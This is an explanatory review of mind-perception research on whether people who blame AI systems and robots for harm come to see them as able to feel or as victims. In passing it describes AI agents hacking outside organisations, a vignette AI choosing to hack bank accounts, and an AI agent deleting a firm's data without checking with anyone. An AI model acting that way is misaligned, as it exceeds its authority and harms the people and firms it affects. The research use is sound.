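# Whether blaming machines makes people see them as victims: the evidence from mind perception research

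## What does it mean to see a mind in a machine, or to blame one?

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to another being or thing, whether or not it has them. People do this constantly with one another and less consistently with animals, gods, companies and machines. Psychologists who study it ask ordinary people questions such as whether a dog can plan or a robot can feel pain, then examine how the answers relate to moral judgments about whom people hold responsible and whom they would hate to hurt. The answers are evidence of how people see the dog or the robot, not of whether it can really plan or feel pain.

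Artificial intelligence has made this subject practically important. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, report that almost half of US adults had used an AI chatbot by June 2026, and they list a growing number of harms, including voice-cloning scams, bad medical advice and AI agents that hacked into outside organisations. People sometimes blame the AI itself for such harms. Blame is the judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm, and a person who blames a machine already partly credits it with a mind. That person might also come to think that the machine can be hurt and that someone ought to protect it. They would then see it as a victim, meaning an entity that people see both as able to suffer and as wronged. Blame might also have the opposite effect, because people sometimes deny that a wrongdoer has ordinary human feelings, and they may do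 the same to a machine.

### The 2007 mind survey

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from a one-page paper by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus of seven weeks, a baby, a girl of five, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single question. Respondents who chose the survey on pain, for example, compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling it. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more.

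The researchers averaged the answers to give every character a score for each capacity. They then used principal components analysis to find the smallest number of underlying dimensions that could account for how the capacities rose and fell together across the 13 characters. The analysis produced two dimensions. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide, intend and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Of the 18 units of variation, one for each capacity, experience accounted for 15.85 (88 per cent) and agency for 1.46 (8 per cent).

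Kismet scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents had read that this "sociable" robot picked up social signals and answered with "his own", through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, place its agency between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman. God's ratings were similar, with a great deal of agency and little experience.

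Gray and colleagues linked mind perception to morality by asking people which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which would be more painful to harm. They then correlated the answers with the two dimensions, agency and experience. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.) Deserving punishment correlated much more strongly with agency (r = 0.82) than with experience (r = 0.22), while reluctance to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (r = 0.85) than with agency (r = 0.26). Gray and colleagues tied this to Aristotle's distinction between a moral agent, who can do right or wrong and so deserve praise or blame, and a moral patient, who can be wronged or benefited and so is owed moral concern. On this picture, people hold an entity responsible because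 it seems to think and act, and protect it because it seems to feel.

Both correlations rest on 13 characters, one of which was a machine. More importantly, they compare different characters with one another. They show, for example, that people would rather punish a man than a frog. A survey of this design cannot show how doing something wrong affects people's view of a single character, such as a robot.

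Psychologists also still dispute the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, pointed out that respondents in 2007 compared characters on one capacity at a time, a method that shows how people sort beings but not necessarily how they divide up mental life. In their four studies, each participant judged one or two entities, at first only a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Three clusters appeared every time: body (hunger, pain, fatigue), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (memory, seeing, pursuing a goal). When they used the 2007 method, they reproduced the 2007 result. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, noted that several of the original capacities barely favour either dimension (consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency). With a longer list, Malle also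 found three dimensions, one for feeling and two that split agency, with moral and mental self-regulation in one and perceiving, remembering and communicating in the other. The number rose to five when participants described the capacities they would want a robot to have. Others defend a single scale running from no mind to full mind, and the 88 per cent of variance that experience explained in 2007 gives them some support. Pain and hunger stay together in both three-way schemes, so the part of experience that matters most for victimhood seems to hold up fairly well. The two-way scheme may blur the difference between a machine that seems ashamed and one that seems to hurt.

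### What people see in machines now

The best recent survey of mind perception comes from Ladak and colleagues, who recruited 975 US adults, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities, drawn from a pool of 26 that included 14 AI systems. For each entity, they answered eight questions on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), two each on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. Moral patiency, also called moral standing, is the degree to which people think an entity's treatment matters for its own sake. The moral agency questions asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

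Numbers on such a scale have no unit, so a robot's 17 for pain is meaningful only when compared with the numbers that the same people gave to a rock or a cat. It does not mean that people think the robot feels 17 per cent of what a human feels, or that they are 17 per cent sure it feels anything.

| Average rating, 0–100 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
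| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, a program that plays the game Diplomacy: 39.4 | Rock: 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | Plate: 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | Plate: 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral standing | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | Rock: 11.7 | 95.4 |

ChatGPT was rated around the middle of the AIs for agency. Its experience rating did not differ reliably from that of a rock or a hard drive. Its moral agency rating matched a cat's, and its moral standing rating was above the rock's but far below an ant's. "Far" here means a large effect size, measured by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Ladak and colleagues count a d of 0.8 or more as large and 0.5 to 0.8 as medium. A gap is statistically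 significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large. In a sample of 975 even a trivial gap can be significant, so effect size is usually more useful.

People attribute more responsibility than mind to machines. The Tesla's rating for moral agency was about as high as a chimpanzee's and well above its own rating for planning and self-control. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the moral agency rating may be high because cars can kill people, but they did not test this.

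They did test how the ratings depend on one another, using regression, which estimates how much one rating differs for each extra point on another while holding the rest constant. Among the 14 AIs, ten extra points of experience went with 4.3 more points of moral standing, and ten extra points of agency with 2.0. For moral agency, agency and experience counted about equally, at 2.8 and 2.6 points. A further model covered all 26 entities and let these relationships differ between AIs and everything else. In it, ten extra points of agency went with 2.5 more points of moral standing for an AI, but only 1.3 for a person, an animal or a river. Experience also counted for a little more in AIs (5.2 points against 4.3). But AIs had a much lower baseline. If an AI and another entity both scored 30 for agency and 10 for experience, the model would predict a moral standing of about 27 for the AI and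 41 for the other.

If people blame machines because machines seem to plan and act, the extra weight of agency means that some moral standing could come with the blame, even where nobody thinks the machine feels anything. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, offers a hint of this from a different design. In the study, 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm artificial entities whose features varied at random. The two features that affected their judgments most were the expression of emotion and the capacity for moral judgment, and the 2007 survey classed moral judgment under agency.

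There are reasons for caution about the slopes. The comparison between AIs and other entities was exploratory. The AIs' experience ratings are so close to the bottom of the scale that much of the variation in their mind ratings is in agency. The agency and experience ratings together explain only about 18 per cent of the differences in AIs' moral standing. Having a body also seems to matter, since the four AIs with the highest moral standing all have one.

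Other surveys give a less settled picture, mainly because they ask different questions. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found in a sample of 529 that people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking. Ladak and colleagues, who asked about planning and self-control, found middling agency. Both found low ratings for experience. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), majorities in recent surveys claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. Yet Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10 per cent believed ChatGPT was sentient, defined there as able to have positive and negative experiences. The wording helps explain the gap. "Conscious" can mean little more than aware, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes one of the surveys behind the high figures as showing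 that people were willing to grant "some possibility" of consciousness. Answers about pain are much more clearly negative. When Nguyen and colleagues asked participants in 2026 about the AI systems they used every day, 66 per cent gave a zero for both pain and pleasure.

### Cause, responsibility, blame, punishment and liability

"Holding a machine accountable" can mean at least five things, and experiments often measure one of them and draw conclusions about the rest. To cause a harm is to bring it about, as a falling tree can. To be responsible is to have a duty or a task, or to be the one who must answer for how things went. To be blameworthy is to be at fault. To punish is to impose a penalty for that fault, and a person can blame a friend for years without doing so. To be legally liable is to be obliged by law to pay or otherwise make up for a harm, and a company can be liable even if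 its managers did nothing blameworthy.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, separated eight notions of responsibility and gave each its own statement to rate. They ran two experiments, each with 200 participants, about bail decisions in which either a human or an AI was the adviser or decision-maker. The liability statement was that the agent "should compensate those harmed by the re-offense", and the blame statement was that it "should be blamed" for violating the defendant's rights. Participants assigned blame, liability and causal responsibility about equally to AI and humans. But they assigned far more of the forward-looking kinds to humans, such as having the task of protecting the defendant, or the authority to, so an experimenter who asked only about blame would have concluded that people treat the two alike.

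People also judge cause and blame differently, and an AI that follows orders can get much less blame than one that acts on its own while still being seen as a substantial cause of the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used vignette experiments, in which participants answer questions about a short story whose details vary at random between groups. In one version, a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 points out of 100 for blame and the user 45. In another version, the user orders the hacking and the AI carries it out. Participants gave that AI 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame, while the user got 82 for cause and 87 for blame.

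In the first of these results, participants blamed the AI more than the user by an average of 33 points, an effect size of 0.66. Because every participant rated both, the effect size here is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the individual gaps, so that standard deviation must have been about 50 points. With a spread that wide, a good many participants probably blamed the user as much as the AI or more.

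Judging an act wrong is different from blaming whoever did it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a human, a company and a robot for the same decision. They rated the act about equally wrong in all three cases, but blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in nearly every version of the story.

Public judgment and the law diverge most on liability. An AI system is not a legal person in American law, meaning it cannot hold rights or duties as humans and companies do, so no court can find it at fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to act as mock jurors and assign fault in cases such as a voice-clone scam and an AI agent deleting a firm's data. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI a share of the fault in at least one. One juror put 65 per cent on the AI because it had deleted the data "without checking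 with anyone first", and saw no reason to separately blame the company that deployed it. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault. In 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share then moved to the user or the injured person instead of all going to the company. A stricter count, which allows for everyone's share growing in proportion, puts the figure at 27 per cent. Blaming a machine thus affects people whether or not anyone feels sorry for the machine.

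### From blame to rights

Blaming machines might lead people to see them as victims through a series of steps. People who blamed a machine for a harm would come to see it as more able to feel. Because it seemed to feel, they would grant it moral standing and therefore support legal rights for it. If enough people did so, politicians would come under pressure to provide those rights.

Researchers use mediation analysis to test chains like this, in which one thing affects another through something in between. Ladak and colleagues cite the example that people see more agency in robots that look more human, and are therefore more willing to punish them. To calculate the effect that passes through the middle step, researchers multiply the effects of the two links. Suppose, purely for illustration, that blaming a robot raised its experience rating by 5 points. If each point of experience brings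 0.43 points of moral standing, as the slope among AIs suggests, the part of the effect that passes through perceived feeling is 5 × 0.43, or about 2 points out of 100. Each further link means another multiplication, so a chain of modest links produces a very small effect at the end. A well-known weakness of the method is that experimenters can randomly assign who reads about a blameworthy robot, but not how much feeling each reader then sees in it. A general fondness for robots could raise both perceived feeling and moral standing, making it look as if one caused the other.

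The link from blame to perceived feeling is the most doubtful. Moral typecasting, the claim that people who see someone as a moral agent see them less as a moral patient, predicts that blame lowers perceived feeling. Dyadic completion, the claim that people who see a wrongdoer go on to supply a suffering victim, leaves room for other outcomes. Mistreating a robot, as distinct from blaming it, may also make it seem more able to feel. In an early measurement by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors who gave the AI more fault tended to rate the experience of the AI systems they used themselves slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence is also weak because the jurors rated chatbots from their own lives, not the system they had just blamed, and two thirds of the answers were zero, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

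Moral standing is more firmly linked to perceived feeling, at least as a correlation. Perceived agency may also contribute to moral standing, and a study that measured only perceived pain and pleasure would miss that.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* notes that people who think chatbots are conscious, and who take this to mean that chatbots can feel good or bad, may believe they deserve protection from harm, which could affect law and policy. *AI and Consciousness* explains why this matters, citing warnings from Yoshua Bengio, Nick Bostrom and others that indiscriminate rights for AI systems, such as a right to continued existence, could eventually endanger humanity.

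## Does theory predict that a blamed machine will look like a victim?

The step from blame to perceived feeling is the doubtful one, and the best-known theory of it makes no single prediction. Kurt Gray, one of the three psychologists behind the 2007 mind survey, developed the theory of dyadic morality with several co-authors. It holds that people understand wrongdoing as something one mind does to another, the two forming a dyad, or pair. Moral typecasting and dyadic completion both follow from this idea. Typecasting implies that a blamed machine will seem less able to feel, but completion allows it to look like a sufferer if someone mistreats it. A third possibility, that blame leads people to see more of every kind of mind in the machine, has some basis in the same research.

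### The two minds in a wrong

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people carry a mental template of immorality, which is a picture of the typical case rather than a definition. Most people picture a dog with fur, for example, but still recognise a hairless Chihuahua as a dog. The typical immoral act has an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. The mind survey linked the agent's role to agency and the patient's to experience.

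Schein and Gray (2018) present a later and fuller version of the theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, where a moral judgment has three ingredients: the act breaks a norm, it provokes negative feeling, and people perceive harm in it. A diner who spits in his own soup and eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but they do not see this as immoral in the way that cruelty is, because there is no victim. "Harm" here means that an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable patient, so a bad fall or an earthquake does not count. The intention, the vulnerability and the causal link between them are all matters of perception and degree.

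Schein and Gray then describe two processes that run in opposite directions. In dyadic comparison, people compare an act with the template, and the better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. Gray's group tested this with an invented verb, "gish". Under time pressure, participants condemned a man more for gishing a woman if he acted intentionally, and more if she cried than if she laughed, although they could not know what he had done to her.

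In dyadic completion, people who already think an act is wrong tend to supply whichever part of the template is missing, such as a victim. In one experiment, participants rated whether acts such as rubbing faeces on a Bible had victims. Those who had to answer fast perceived more harm than those with time to think, which Schein and Gray take as evidence that people perceive a victim intuitively and only later reason that there is none. People can also start from suffering and supply a culprit. Gray, Young and Waytz cite a medieval case in which people tried and hanged a pig found beside a dead child.

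The two processes can reinforce each other. An act that seems slightly harmful comes to seem slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray call this the dyadic loop and use it to explain how matters of taste, such as smoking, turn into moral issues.

Dyadic completion normally leads people to infer whichever party is missing from a wrong, either the one who did it or the one who suffered it. When people blame a robot for hurting someone, the sufferer is already known, so the theory doesn't require them to see feeling in the robot. Completion can make people see the robot as a victim only if they think a wrong was done to it.

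### The typecasting experiments

Typecasting comes from the same template. A theft needs a thief and an owner, and they must be different people. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, argued that people extend this division of roles to their general view of a person, so that someone they see as a moral agent, whether hero or villain, seems less able to be wronged or hurt, even in unrelated situations. In one study, participants imagined 14 people, from Hitler and the Dalai Lama to an orphan and a network administrator, stepping barefoot on broken glass. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants thought he or she would feel (r = −0.67).

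That result is a correlation across very unusual people. Gray and Wegner also ran experiments in which they changed how blameworthy someone was, and one of these comes closest to the question about machines. They recruited 42 people on and near a university campus, in shopping centres and at train stations. Participants were told about Michael and Jeffrey, who worked for an environmentally friendly company and were trying to bring in polluting policies to raise its profits. Jeffrey took the lead and fired an employee who objected, while Michael agreed but played a smaller part. Participants compared the men on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 meaning they could not decide. They put more of the blame on Jeffrey, with an average of 5.24. They then read that someone had spilled hot coffee on both men, and judged who felt more pain. The average was 3.64,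 which leans towards Michael, the less blameworthy man, by about a third of a standard deviation. In a parallel study with 50 people, Jeffrey instead led a protest against the polluting policies, and the lean towards Michael was more than twice as large (3.16). Praise therefore seemed to make a man look tougher than blame did.

Another experiment tested whether any show of initiative has this effect. Some of the 103 participants were told that Jeffrey persuaded Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, and the others that he persuaded Michael to book certain flights for a business trip. Participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael, by about the same amount in both stories. Both men then tripped and scraped their hands. Participants thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey after the unpaid bill (3.47), but saw no reliable difference after the flight booking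 (4.09). If the same holds for machines, people would see an AI as less able to feel when they condemn it, but not merely because it plans well.

Gray and Wegner also tested how one person's role affects the way people see someone nearby. Seventy-six participants read about David, a science teacher, sharing a train compartment with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened eleven-year-old orphan. Terrorists board the train and decide to torture everyone, and later the passengers revolt. Participants thought David could stand less torture when he sat beside the pilot than when he sat beside the orphan, a difference of about half a point on a four-point scale. Beside the orphan, they gave him more responsibility for the revolt. A robot might similarly look more like a culprit in a story that dwells on the person it injured, and more vulnerable in a story about the company that owns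 it. (A simpler explanation would also fit, since almost any adult looks tough next to a scared child.)

In all but the last of these experiments, participants compared two men directly, so their answers cannot show whether Jeffrey had come to seem less sensitive or Michael more so. This weakness matters for machines. Michael, the junior partner who was dragged along, may simply have attracted sympathy. Gray and Wegner say they often used direct comparison because it picks up small effects, and some of the effects were harder to detect without it in early tests. They also worried that such explicit questions could let participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

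### Three predictions, with numbers

Suppose people give a care robot 30 out of 100 for agency and 10 for experience, which would be ordinary scores for an AI in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. Then they blame it for something. The directions of the changes below come from the theories, but their sizes are invented.

Under typecasting, agency rises and experience falls, say to 35 and 5. Under dyadic completion, blame alone leaves experience at 10, and experience rises only when people think someone has wronged the robot. Under the general-mind account, agency and experience rise together, say to 35 and 15, because people who hold the robot responsible for what it does begin to treat it as having a mind.

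The typecasting paper itself provides a basis for the general-mind account. A 2007 study found that agency and experience are separate dimensions, which seems to conflict with typecasting's claim that one falls as the other rises. Gray and Wegner answered that the same data also fit a pair of axes rotated by 45 degrees. One new axis is the sum of agency and experience, which measures how much mind an entity has overall. The other is agency minus experience, which measures how far the entity is a doer or a feeler. In the example, the robot starts with a sum of 40 and a difference of 20. Under typecasting, blame leaves the sum at 40 and raises the difference to 30. Under the general-mind account, it raises the sum to 50 and leaves the difference at 20. The rotation allows either change but doesn't establish which one blame produces.

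Some of the evidence already described leans towards the general-mind account. In the 2007 survey, the characters people thought most deserved punishment also scored slightly higher on experience. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people assigned more moral responsibility to the AIs they credited with more feeling. But both patterns compare different entities, so blaming a particular robot could still make people see less feeling in it.

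Typecasting is also hard to test on machines, because people already rate AIs close to the bottom of the scale for experience. These ratings have little room to fall after blame, so an experiment that finds no change may have missed a small drop. They have plenty of room to rise, and a rise would be clearer evidence against typecasting than no change would be for it.

### A care robot, stage by stage

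Suppose the robot lifts residents out of bed in a nursing home. One morning it drops a man and breaks his hip, and his family and the newspapers blame the robot. The home orders the robot destroyed, and before the order takes effect the robot says it is sorry. The table shows how capable of feeling each account predicts the robot will seem.

| What happens | Typecasting | Dyadic completion | General mind |
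|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the man | Falls, if people see a wrong and not a fault | No change, because the man is the sufferer | Rises, if people see an act and not a fault |
| People blame the robot | Falls further | No change, unless the blame seems unfair | Rises further |
| The home orders its destruction | Stays low while people see a culprit | Rises, if the order seems wrong | Stays raised |
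| The robot says it is sorry | Rises only if people stop seeing a culprit | Rises further, if people already see a victim | Rises again |

When a robot injures someone, much depends on whether people see a wrong at all. If they think a motor failed, they see the robot as no more a moral agent than a broken lift, and neither typecasting nor the general-mind account applies. Completion is most useful here for explaining why anyone blames the robot. People see a man with a broken hip and look for a mind that did it to him.

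Typecasting and the general-mind account disagree most directly about blame. Typecasting predicts that the people who blame the robot most will think it feels least, while the general-mind account predicts that they will think it feels most. Completion predicts no relation between blaming the robot and thinking it can feel, with one exception. Some people may think the home is using the robot as a scapegoat for its own understaffing. They would see the home as the wrongdoer and the robot as its target, so the robot could look like a victim to them when other people blame it.

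When the home orders the robot destroyed, the home becomes the agent. Under completion, people will then look for a victim only if they think the order is wrong. Someone who regards it as a sensible safety measure sees no wrongdoer and so has no reason to look for a victim. Even someone who objects may see someone other than the robot as the victim, such as a resident who had grown fond of it.

Typecasting predicts that people who blame the robot will readily accept its destruction. In Gray and Wegner's final study, participants divided imaginary pain pills between pairs of people, and the serial killer Ted Bundy received the most. Participants may simply have wanted to punish him, but they also gave more pain to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher or a radiology technician. One participant explained that the Dalai Lama "can take the pain".

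Typecasting does allow people to start seeing a wrongdoer as a victim. Gray, Young and Waytz suggest that pain may turn an offender from an agent into a patient, which could help explain why people want to see offenders suffer. Schein and Gray add that the more a wrongdoer seems to suffer, for instance after harsh punishment, the less responsible he seems. On this reading, people could come to pity the condemned robot, but they would then have to blame it less. Under the general-mind account, a person could condemn the robot and feel sorry for it at the same time.

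An apology is the hardest stage for typecasting to explain, because it places the robot in both roles. The robot acts as an agent by admitting that it did wrong, and it also implies that it feels regret. Typecasting implies that people will see it in only one role, so those who hear regret should blame it less and those who hear an admission should think it feels less. The general-mind account predicts that people will credit it with both agency and feeling. Under completion, an apology should make the robot seem more like a sufferer to people who already thought its destruction unjust, and have little effect on anyone else.

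People may not go through these stages in order. *The Prototype Model of Blame* argues that blame does not follow a fixed sequence, and that everything a person knows about a case is instead drawn towards one underlying picture. A reader who learns about the injury, the blame and the destruction order from one news story may form a single overall impression, and the story's emphasis could then determine who looks like the victim.

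### How well the theory stands up

The evidence that blame reduces perceived feeling is weak, even for humans. The study of the polluting managers had 42 participants, and its result only just reached statistical significance. Even if the true effect were the size Gray and Wegner measured, a repeat with another 42 people would reach significance only a little more than half the time. The restaurant study's result comes from 50 people who read about the unpaid bill, and the effect was about the same size.

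FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2009 work, and it succeeded. In 2018, *Many Labs 2*, which repeated well-known experiments across many samples, found that people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult. The effect was large (d = 0.95, against 0.80 originally). But almost any theory of morality would predict this, and the result concerns responsibility, so it doesn't show whether blaming an adult makes him seem to feel less pain.

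A direct test of that link is overdue. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, planned one at the University of Hong Kong with the psychologist Gilad Feldman. A journal reviews and accepts the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result cannot stop publication. Xiao planned three studies with much larger samples than the originals, better rating scales and extra conditions. According to a poster for the project, these changes were needed because the original studies had too few participants, measured each judgment with a single question, and did not fully test the claim that heroes and villains are typecast alike. Xiao's summary left blanks where the results would go, and no published results appear to exist. Until someone publishes such a replication, typecasting is best treated as a plausible but modestly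 supported idea about how people see wrongdoers.

Other psychologists have objected to the template itself. Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2012), in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, argued that people sometimes judge an act wrong when it clearly harms nobody, and that blame does not always require agency. If they are right, people could blame a robot without seeing any mind in it, and blaming it might not change their view of whether it can feel. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) considered dyadic completion a valuable discovery but thought the theory did not yet capture the complexity of real moral judgments.

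Schein and Gray conceded that the early claims went beyond the evidence. On harmless wrongs, they mainly reply that researchers, not participants, had decided that nobody was hurt. Participants often do perceive harm in such acts, especially when they must answer quickly, and they continue to perceive it after an experimenter tells them there is none. To the objection that people also condemn mere recklessness, they reply that a drunk driver who gets home safely still makes people think of what might have happened. These replies are fairly convincing about harm but answer the objection about agency less well. Schein and Gray allow that anything can be an agent if people perceive intentions in it. That covers the medieval pig but may not cover machines. The high responsibility rating for Tesla's self-driving system seems to reflect more blame than the mind people perceive in it would explain.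 The typecasting experiments cannot help here, because several of them used blame itself to measure moral agency.

A more technical criticism comes from research on how people sort things into categories. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that the theory's proponents treat an intentional agent and a suffering patient as necessary and sufficient for a moral wrong, whereas people's categories shift with context. This seems partly unfair, because Schein and Gray explicitly reject strict definitions and describe the template as fuzzy. But the critics also doubt that any fixed template, even a fuzzy one, can account for how much people's sorting varies between occasions.

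Because observers decide who the agent and the patient are, the theory can explain very different reactions to the same event. Schein and Gray explain the blaming of rape victims as "dyadic reversal", in which some people see the attacker as the one who was wronged. By the same reasoning, the theory could explain pity for a robot that broke a man's hip as a reversal of roles, and a lack of pity as typecasting. An experiment can therefore count against the theory only if the researchers also ask participants who they think wronged whom.

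## Do people blame machines for harm, and what makes them do it?

People do blame machines, but usually less than they blame the humans involved. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real AI failures, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average they gave 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to the programmers, 35 to the company and 17 to the government. If people must think a machine can feel before they blame it, everyone who blames an AI is already partway to seeing it as a possible victim. If they need only think that it plans and acts, blame could become common without anyone feeling sorry for the machine.

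### Robots and mere machines

The cleanest evidence comes from three experiments in *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023). In the first, 145 people each read eight short accident reports drawn from 24 settings. In one, a sharp metal rod impaled a factory worker in the shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was, but the reports were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame. The label barely changed how much they blamed the human safety manager.

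The second experiment, with 143 people, added questions about experience, such as whether the robot or machine could feel emotions. Again, calling it a robot rather than a machine raised agency (by 0.30 points) and blame (by 0.35). Experience barely changed (0.01) and was near the bottom of the scale under both labels. With experience held constant, the label raised agency by 0.28 points, and each point of agency was associated with 0.54 points of blame. Agency therefore accounted for about 0.15 of the 0.34-point rise in blame, leaving more than half unexplained.

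Participants who saw more feeling in the robots and machines blamed them more, by 0.71 points for each point of experience. But those participants also saw more agency, and the figure fell to 0.05 once Dawtry and Callan took agency into account. The margin of error is wide, from −0.27 to 0.39, because hardly anyone saw any feeling. The experiment therefore shows that people can blame a machine they think feels nothing, but not whether they would blame it more if they thought it did feel.

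Blame might also make people see more agency in a machine, rather than the reverse. Dawtry and Callan did not test this in their first two experiments, but argued that people would have no reason to blame one machine more than another for the same harm unless they already saw a difference between them. Their third experiment provides better evidence. In it, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot with either basic or advanced capabilities and rated its agency before reading about a military raid in which the robot opened fire and a civilian girl died of her wounds.

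The advanced robot scored 4.24 for agency against 3.15 for the basic one, a large effect (d = 0.99). It also scored higher for blame, at 3.53 against 2.95, but this effect was small (d = 0.33). Participants rated the blame of the officer who ordered the robot's deployment at about 5 in both versions. Dawtry and Callan did not measure experience this time. The advanced robot had touch sensors, so it may have seemed slightly more sensitive as well as more capable.

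*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, by Kneer and Stuart, more directly varied a robot's capacity for feeling. Its 347 US participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser despite knowing of a 20 per cent risk that it will pollute the groundwater. The basic version of Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "yield" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all these concepts, could hold a conversation and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel. The third also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress", for example, from running low on battery.

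Participants blamed the basic robot much less than the other two. Differences between the robots accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in blame, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors (partial eta squared). Adding emotions made no significant difference to blame. The researchers suggest that people start to blame a robot when they think it understands other minds, but the second robot had several abilities that the basic one lacked, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. They did not ask participants whether the third robot seemed to feel anything, and participants may not have believed that a flat battery distressed it.

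### Two studies in which feeling seems to matter

Joo's results point the other way. In the study of real AI failures, each extra point participants gave an AI for experience on a seven-point scale was associated with 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with 1.0 for each extra point of agency. The two experience questions were about whether the AI could feel emotions and whether it had a personality, not about pain. An AI with a personality may seem more like someone with motives than someone who can suffer.

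Joo then ran two experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that either had no personal details or was described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a love of *Star Wars*. These details raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7. They also raised ratings of its agency (from 2.88 to 3.69) and experience (from 1.48 to 2.06), so we cannot separate the effects of agency and experience on fault. In the other, 101 people read about a video service's AI that showed violent clips to a three-year-old. Participants gave the AI 10.2 per cent of the responsibility when it was described as a guitar-playing "Tony" who could make intentional decisions, and 5.8 per cent without that description (d = 0.35). The difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

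Tony's description raised ratings of experience by about one point and ratings of agency by about three quarters of a point. Based on the first study's figures, these changes should raise responsibility by 4.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from experience. The actual rise was 4.4. This gives some support to Joo's view that feeling matters, but with only 101 participants, the true rise could be anywhere from zero to about nine points.

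In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) studied people who had lost out themselves. They analysed 48 Japanese adults in their twenties who played a game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer in turn. In each of ten rounds, both players secretly chose to take more or to give way. If only one took, that player won 100 yen and the other won 20. If both took, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither won anything. Each opponent took six times and gave way four times, in random order. The researchers falsely told participants that past players had averaged 500 yen. Even perfect guessing would have earned only 520 yen, so everyone fell short. Participants then rated how responsible they and their opponent were, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other.

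Participants held the robot more responsible relative to themselves when they saw more experience in it (r = 0.34), and less responsible when they saw more agency in it (r = −0.43). Neither correlation was significant for the woman or the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows who caused a failure, people who think the robot is clever conclude that the mistake was their own, and that a robot with emotions may seem to have a selfish motive.

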